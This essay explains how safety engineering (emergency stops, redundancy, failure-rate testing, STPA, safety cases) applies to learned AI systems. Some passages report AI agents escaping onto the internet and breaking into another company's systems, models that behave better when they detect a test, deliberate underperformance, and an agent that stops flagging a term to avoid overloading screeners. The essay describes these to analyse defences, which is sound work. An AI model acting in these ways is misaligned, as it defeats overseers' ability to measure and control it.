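| Time to act | Yes, with enough clearance | Yes, below a certain speed | If the text waits for a check | If the change waits for a check |
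| Working backup | Brakes | Backup brakes and steering | A refusal | Restoring the old data |
| Separate monitor | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |

The robot arm is the easiest case. Factories surround such arms with fences and place light curtains, which are rows of light beams, across the openings. If a hand interrupts a beam, a relay cuts the power and springs clamp the brakes. The arm must stop before the hand reaches it, so if a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.6 metres from the arm's reach. This works however complicated the program that moves the arm is. A gripper that opens when the power is cut could drop an engine on someone, so designers use grippers that stay closed without power.

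The chatbot has an easy safe state, which is silence, but its hazard is very hard to measure. Silence does no harm in most conversations, although someone who asks how to treat a severe allergic reaction may be worse off if the answer stops halfway. A simple program can catch a few specific hazards, such as most leaked credit card numbers, because these have a standard length and a check digit calculated from the other digits. No such test exists for bad medical advice. If a service displays text while the model is still writing, the monitor also has too little time, because the user has read the first half of a harmful sentence before the second half exists. The service can solve this by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, but the user then has to wait.

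A software agent may have no safe state until someone builds one. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's 50,000 prices from pounds to euros and someone stops it after 20,000. Nothing in the database shows which prices are in euros and which are still in pounds. Stopping the agent has corrupted the data, even though every step it took was correct.

Database engineers solved this problem decades ago with transactions. Before each change, the database writes the old value to a log on disk. Other programs still read the old prices until the agent sends a final instruction to commit all the changes. If the agent stops or the power fails before then, the database uses the log to restore the old values. As in Robinson's track circuit, the system reaches its safe state when a signal fails to arrive.

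An interlock also works well just before the commit. A short program can check that there are still 50,000 prices and that each new price equals the old one multiplied by the exchange rate. If the agent has converted some prices twice, the check fails and the database discards the changes. Moving records between two databases takes more care, but the agent can copy everything and delete the originals only after a similar check passes.

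Rolling back a database transaction can't undo what happens outside the database. If the agent has already emailed the new prices to customers or paid a supplier, restoring the old data doesn't unsend the email or return the money.

### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis show that a safe state can become unsafe when many machines enter it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars began stopping in the middle of the street. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing there with their hazard lights flashing.

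Waymo programs its cars to follow a cautious rule and treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally ask for a "confirmation check" before it goes on. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent far more requests than usual. A backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

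A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. Every car gets an answer almost at once. If a blackout raises the number to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by:

60 − 40 = 20 requests a minute

After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented, and real cars would stop sending new requests while they waited, so the queue would grow more slowly. But the example shows how staff can cope for months with requests that arrive independently, then be overwhelmed in one evening when a blackout makes them all arrive together.

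Stopping was a reasonable choice for each car on its own. A car that waits a few seconds at a dark junction delays a handful of people and avoids a possible crash. But when dozens wait for many minutes, they can fill the junctions, and the next car can't clear the road even if it gets its answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

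Waymo's good crash record doesn't reflect this kind of harm, because a stationary car blocking a street isn't a crash. The third and fourth of the five conditions also have to hold for the whole fleet. The backup relied on people to respond, and there were too few of them.

A kerbside parking space is a safer place to stop than the middle of a lane, though it is harder to reach. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. The company also promised a software update that would give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce the number of requests to staff in the next blackout, but another citywide event, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure, could still overwhelm them. A more general solution would be for each car to park itself if it gets no answer within a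 set time.

### Halting an AI job

OpenAI built an emergency stop for its research computers in 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including model training and testing, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the training job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks the company's servers to run the model, the servers check its permission and refuse if someone has stopped the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

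Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from those jobs until it is working again. This is the closed circuit principle of railway signalling, with a valid permission taking the place of the current in the rails. It suits research because a training run can be paused safely. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so a false alarm wastes time and computing power but injures nobody. A hospital that relied on a model for urgent work might not accept the same rule.

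Thirty-five seconds is a long time for a computer. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 700 metres in that time. An agent that gives one command every two seconds could give 17 more, and a thousand such agents could give about 17,500. Programs the agent has already started may also keep running, because the servers refuse only new requests to the model.

The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the delay:

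time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

The first two parts can be much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an automatic stop didn't work as expected and staff ended a training run by hand about two and a half hours after the first alert. To rely on an emergency stop, an operator has to test the whole sequence regularly, as a factory tests its light curtains.

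Operators can also slow the agent down, just as the monitor slows a car in fog. If *L* is the largest acceptable loss and *T* is the total time to stop, the agent may work no faster than:

highest rate = *L* / *T*

Suppose a monitor takes 60 seconds to notice that an agent is deleting the wrong customer records, and halting the agent takes another 35. If the company can tolerate the loss of 20 records, the agent's deletion limit is 20 / 95, or about 0.21 records a second. At that rate, deleting 50,000 records would take almost three days. A company that needs to work faster would do better to increase *L* by keeping backups, so that it could restore whatever the agent deleted.

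A rate limit doesn't protect a database that one command can delete. For that command, the company needs an interlock, such as a rule on the database server that holds every mass deletion for 24 hours and lets a person cancel it.

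## Do redundancy and failure-rate targets work for learned systems?

Some hazards, such as bad medical advice, can't be measured well enough to trigger an interlock. Engineers with an unreliable component can also install several and combine their outputs by voting, or measure how often it fails and accept it if the rate is low enough. Both methods work well for worn-out relays and flipped bits. Voting is much less effective against the mistakes of learned models, and a measured failure rate holds only under conditions similar to those of the test.

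### Two-of-three voting

Suppose three units do the same job and each fails on 1 case in 1,000. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the others no more likely. A voter passes on the majority's answer, so the system fails only when at least two units fail. With *p* for the failure rate of one unit, the probability is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

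That is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single unit.

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that strikes all three at once, such as a shared power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. All three units then fail together on 1 case in 10,000, and the voter can't help. Each unit's other failures occur at a rate of 0.0009, which gives:

0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000102

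| Share of failures with a common cause | Failure rate after voting |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 330,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,800 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more units barely changes this. With five units instead of three, independent failures would defeat the vote only about 7 times in a billion, but the common cause would still defeat it once in 10,000.

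For learned errors, three copies of one model belong in the bottom row of the table because they have the same weights. Voting among the copies still protects against a flipped bit in one of them.

Since a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, voting over several runs removes mistakes that occur in only a few of them. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes work for a mathematics competition, uses a standard formula for the benefit. If *ρ* is the average correlation between errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), *N* answers are worth this many independent ones:

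*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between answers is 0.3, eight answers are worth only about 2.6 independent ones, and a million are worth only about 3.3. Giving each run a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, is meant to reduce the correlation, but *Model Capability Dominates* reports that it didn't help and that the model's ability mattered far more.

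### Separately written programs

Long before language models existed, software engineers tried to avoid common causes of failure with N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the computer runs all of them and takes the majority result. The reliability calculation assumes that the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

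Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Many of the programmers had the same difficulties. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

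Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. They concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but by less than the calculation predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

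The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which has a radius of 13. They would therefore report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Programs written by different agents in different languages had this fault.

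Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 cases because at least two of their programs shared a fault.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies have different weights, so they could make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on a public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%,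 compared with 13% for random choice.

Agreement was higher among models from the same company or with the same basic design, and among more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would then agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together.

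On programming tasks, however, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Their paper, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems. They counted how often two programs failed the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, so the results don't directly conflict. It remains unclear whether models will fail more alike as they improve.

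Both teams found that failures overlapped far more often than they would if they were independent, which limits how much voting can help. In the programming tests, voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

A group of models that votes on answers can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the others.

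*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events cause errors in everyone's forecasts, but the usual figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

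### Which kinds of diversity help?

Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt had almost no benefit, using different programming languages had a small one, and using different models had the largest. Different models help less when they come from the same family. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, shows that a large family whose errors are closely correlated is worth about one independent vote. It proposes that the models in each family first vote among themselves and then cast a single vote.

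An operator can't inspect the training of a company's private model, but can compare its answers with those of other models. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with file compression in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. If two texts have many patterns in common, a compressed file of both is not much bigger than a compressed file of one. Tieman and Markou measured how much structure 38 models shared in their answers to open-ended prompts, then looked at the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

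On a scale where 0 is the level of shared mistakes expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar structure averaged 0.167 and pairs with the least similar structure averaged 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers had no such effect (the averages were 0.141 and 0.139). The method could help an operator choose between candidates, but the link was weak for individual pairs, and even the most different models shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

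Redundancy works better when the units get their information in different ways. A laser scanner and a camera share few weaknesses, and a backup controller with a different design is less likely to repeat the main controller's mistake.

### Stopping when models disagree

If a system has a safe state, two models can be more useful as a check on each other than as voters. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

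A company could treat invoices the same way by paying only when two models read the same amount and sending the rest to a clerk. Suppose each model misreads 10% of difficult invoices, and both misread the same 6%. If they give the same wrong amount in 60% of those cases, the company pays a wrong amount this often:

0.06 × 0.6 = 3.6%

That is much better than 10%, but the clerk has to look at 10.4% of the invoices. These are the 8% that only one model misreads and the 2.4% that both misread differently. The error rates are hypothetical, and the 60% comes from the multiple-choice tests. Two models reading free text might agree less often when both are wrong, in which case the check would catch more errors.

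With more than two models, the operator can decide how many must agree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose this number based on whether a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal. It also shows that when the models' errors are correlated, adding more models can't reduce the error rate of majority voting below a certain minimum.

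### One failure in a billion flight hours

A regulator could limit how often a model makes errors, as an alternative to outvoting them. Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks that any failure condition likely to kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average.

The figure comes from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The FAA assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk among them:

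(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Besides a low probability of catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure cause one. Like FIT targets for chips, the calculated rate covers component failures but not software mistakes, which regulators control through a strict development process. Aviation's billion-hour target therefore offers no ready-made way to certify a learned model, whose errors, like software mistakes, are systematic.

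### How much testing a target needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with a rate of *p* would get through them only 5% of the time:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = 2.996 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

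Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many hours, and a single failure would make the test longer.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that testing can't establish such rates. They considered two ways around this. One was to track the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend, but this still needs far too much testing. The other was to combine several versions, each with a failure rate high enough to measure. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they failed independently. But nobody can assume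 independence after Knight and Leveson's experiment, and checking it at such low rates would again take billions of hours of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is:

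*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an engineer would need 99,000 failure-free hours. Evidence other than testing, such as a careful development process, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no sound way to use it to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

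A chatbot is easier to test than an aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, the developer needs 3 million answers with no harmful ones among them. But judging those answers at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A second model could do it in hours, but Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day would give 1,000 harmful ones daily.

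### Waymo's driving record

Human drivers have accidents often enough that the method becomes practical for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the 3/*p* rule to driverless cars in 2016. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the test would take:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the crashes on those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

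| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The comparison adjusts for injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police and for robotaxis driving in busier parts of each city. The differences are too large to be due to chance. If the figure of 58 is right, then a count of 3 means, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was at least 87% lower than human drivers' rate.

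Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

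This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. It is also the best example so far of a measured failure rate for a system that relies on learned models. The rate could be measured without a full specification of good driving because crashes are easy to recognise and human drivers provide a standard for comparison.

### What the mileage leaves open

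Waymo's driving record doesn't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, even though it is almost as long as the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. That figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but Kalra and Paddock's rate includes all road deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

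The national death rate may also be the wrong standard, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A low crash rate on those roads is weak evidence of safety in freeway construction zones, where Waymo's cars made the mistakes that led to a recall in 2026.

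Software updates cause another problem, because the 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo's total had passed 220 million in March, so the fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to pass the 275-million-mile test on its own. But Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes a month at its usual rate, so a version that doubled that rate would probably stand out within a month or two.

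The arithmetic also treats every mile as an independent trial, but a bad update or an unfamiliar kind of roadworks can affect many cars on the same day. A long record of ordinary days doesn't measure that risk.

IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

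Even Waymo's driving record is short by aviation standards. At an average of 20 miles an hour, its 271 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 220 times as long.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

A failure rate such as the one Bensalem and colleagues define depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker can change that.

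Suppose one prompt in a million makes a company's assistant reveal another customer's data. If the assistant gets 100,000 ordinary requests a day, it will leak data about once every ten days. But an attacker who knows such a prompt can send it repeatedly, and the failure rate for those requests is 100%.

Finding the prompt by random guessing would take a program about 28 hours on average at ten tries a second, and attackers usually have better methods. Once one of them publishes the prompt, anyone can use it on any copy of the model.

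Companies can hire skilled people to attack a model before release and record how long they take to succeed. This roughly indicates how much effort an attack takes, but it can't be converted into a failure rate, because a later attacker may think of a better method.

### Models that behave differently under test

The 3/*p* rule also requires the system to behave in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this condition in millions of diesel cars, as US authorities revealed in 2015. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More official tests would have given the same clean result, and the fraud was discovered because researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

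A learned model could acquire similar behaviour from training without anyone intending it. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, 3 million failure-free test answers put an upper limit on its failure rate only in tests, not in use.

Waymo's crash record avoids this problem because every mile was driven in real traffic. Chatbot developers can do something similar by testing a model on a random sample of real requests, which it can't distinguish from ordinary work. This is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent discovering a way into a bank's computers. Developers can't wait for thousands of real cases, so they have to stage them, and a staged case may contain clues that it isn't real.

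## What do hazard analysis, safety cases and standards add?

Testing shows how often a system fails, but only in situations that someone thought to test. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous situations, ideally before the system is built. It can find mistakes made by the people around a learned model, or in the surrounding software and permissions. These are usually easier to fix than the model's weights, though fixing them doesn't make the model itself more accurate.

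### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, engineers list the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, they write down how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues explain in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

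risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose an AI agent writes changes to an online shop's software and installs them on the live site. The shop's engineers might score a crash of the test server at 3 × 4 × 1 = 12, and a pricing error that the tests miss at 8 × 5 × 7 = 280. They would work on the pricing error first.

The scores can mislead, because a rare disaster (10 × 1 × 4) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 4 × 5) both come to 40. For a learned model, the likelihood score is also mostly a guess, because the model's mistakes depend on the inputs it receives.

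A more basic limitation is that FMEA starts from a part breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 with nothing broken. When its legs unfolded, their sensors registered the jolt as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Each part did what its designers had intended, but nobody had noticed how the parts would interact.

### STPA for an agent that changes live software

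Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. The analyst treats people and machines as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if every part works.

In the shop, the agent installs a change about every four minutes, each after a set of automatic tests. A monitoring program reads the agent's records and alerts an engineer, who can stop the agent or restore the previous version. A manager decides what the agent can access.

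The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes the owners want to avoid. In this case, the losses are wrong charges to customers, a leak of personal data, a site that can't take orders, and loss of control over the shop's software.

Next come hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions are bad. Three of them apply here, adapted from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, who analysed coding agents inside AI companies:

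- The live site runs a change that nobody has checked independently.
- The agent makes changes faster than anyone can detect and reverse them.
- The agent has access that its task doesn't require.

The analyst then draws the control structure. Commands run down from the manager to the engineer, then to the agent, then to the live software. Feedback runs back up through test results, alerts and customers' complaints. For every command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe.

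| | Agent installs a change | Engineer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A known security hole stays open | The agent goes on deleting orders |
| Harmful when given | The change sends customer data to a stranger | The stop interrupts an urgent repair |
| Too early or too late | The change goes live before the tests finish | Several more bad changes are already live |
| Too short or too long | Only two of five servers get the new prices | The stop expires before anyone fixes the cause |

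The next step is to look for causes. In the company documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. With the same delay, the shop's agent would install seven more changes before the engineer saw the alert. The monitor, the agent's connection and the engineer would all be working normally, so an FMEA could easily miss the delay.

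A stop can also come late because the engineer needs a manager's approval, or because an old login still works after the engineer withdraws the agent's permission.

Finally, the analyst turns each hazard into a constraint. If the shop can safely reverse two changes and review takes 30 minutes, the agent may install at most one change every 15 minutes. If that limit fails, the server must hold all new changes until the review catches up. To deal with the old login, the server must check the agent's permission at every installation.

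Ordinary software can enforce all three constraints. STPA is therefore a good way to decide where a system needs interlocks, and it doesn't require knowing the agent's weights.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image product. Using both, they found that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Using STPA, they also found that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late, and that the product team received no feedback from the filter that checked finished images.

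This suggests that STPA finds more, but the same lead author did both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other. The analyses took 10 to 12 hours for each stage of the product, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They used a language model to generate about 250 ways a command could become unsafe and grouped these into about 30 types. Using a related method for early designs, they found that the documents named someone who could allow staff to use a model before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict its use again.

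The researchers also looked at how ordinary work can weaken good safeguards. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation. As the agent writes more of the company's tests, its own habits become the standard for judging its later work. Testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. But public documents can't show whether these problems exist at any real company, and the researchers acknowledge that other analysts would produce a different list.

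Other work extends STPA to the model itself. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, added data collection and training to the control structure and tried this on an emergency braking system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers an agent that flags suspicious conversations for human screeners. The agent might learn that flagging a certain term produces too many false alarms for the screeners to handle, and stop flagging it. STPA can identify this possibility, but only tests or monitoring can show whether a particular agent does it.

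STPA also produces no failure rates because, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, it doesn't deal with likelihood. This omission suits learned models, whose failure rates are hard to measure, but it leaves a company with a long list of hazards and little help in ranking them.

Dobbe argues more broadly for this approach, which he calls system safety. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result and an accurate model of what it controls. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that an analysis that included how a false accusation affects a family would have led to safeguards such as a proper way to appeal.

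He also draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people look for savings. An analysis done only before launch will therefore go out of date. Dobbe's examples show convincingly that harm often comes from a model's surroundings, but they are accidents explained afterwards, so they don't measure how many accidents STPA would prevent.

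### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. One common layout has a claim, an argument for it and the evidence supporting that argument.

Suppose the shop adds a simple program that compares the live prices with an approved list every two minutes. If they differ, it restores the previous version, which takes up to three minutes. The safety case might be:

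- **Claim:** a pricing error by the agent will affect fewer than 100 orders.
- **Argument:** the shop takes at most 10 orders a minute, and an error lasts at most five minutes, so it affects at most 50 orders.
- **Evidence:** a year of order records, 20 timed restorations, and a trial in which the program caught all 30 errors that engineers had planted.

A critic now looks for facts that would defeat the argument. On a sale day the shop might take 40 orders a minute, and 40 × 5 = 200, so the claim fails. The shop could bar the agent from making changes on sale days. Also, by the 3/*p* rule, the trial's 30 successes show with 95% confidence only that the program misses fewer than about one error in ten, and the agent's real errors may not resemble the planted ones.

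Setting out the argument makes these gaps visible. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example of a safety case for frontier AI because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has studied them since 2024. Developers mainly argue either that the model is unable to do the harm, citing its failed attempts in tests, or that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried, citing exercises in which people or models attack the safeguards. The inability argument is simpler, but it stops applying when a more capable model arrives, and it fails if a model deliberately does badly in tests.

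OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases in September 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by automatic scores) continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

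The guidelines cover training, the isolation of the model and the monitoring of its actions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must reply. If anyone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

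The main criticism of safety cases is that they can rationalise a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

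Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where most published safety cases concern a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. For AI, this would mean starting safety work before training, for example by removing material about biological weapons from the data.

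OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training. The required dissent also helps, although the critic works for the same company and may also want the model to succeed.

A newer worry is that AI can write a convincing safety case that no person understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a system should have to explain the case, predict what the system will do, and list what they don't understand. They apply this to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They devised tests of the approver's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether they would distinguish real understanding from rehearsed answers.

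### Standards for learned components

Standards for cars and aircraft are more specific about evidence, because the learned component has a definite job.

| Document | Status | What a learned component may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for cars | Published December 2024 | Perform safety functions, such as detecting pedestrians | Safety requirements, records of the data and its gaps, tests across driving conditions, a safety argument, monitoring after sale |
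| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for all industries | Published January 2024, advice only | Depends on the technology and its role | No binding demands |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft in 2025 | As in TR 5469 | Will turn the advice into requirements |
| EASA guidance, for aviation | Second issue March 2024, proposed rules November 2025 | Assist people or share tasks with them | Defined operating conditions, data quality, controlled training, explanations that users can follow |
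| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, for aviation | In draft in 2025 | Perform aircraft functions once training has ended | Requirements traced through data and model, and checks that the installed version matches the trained one |

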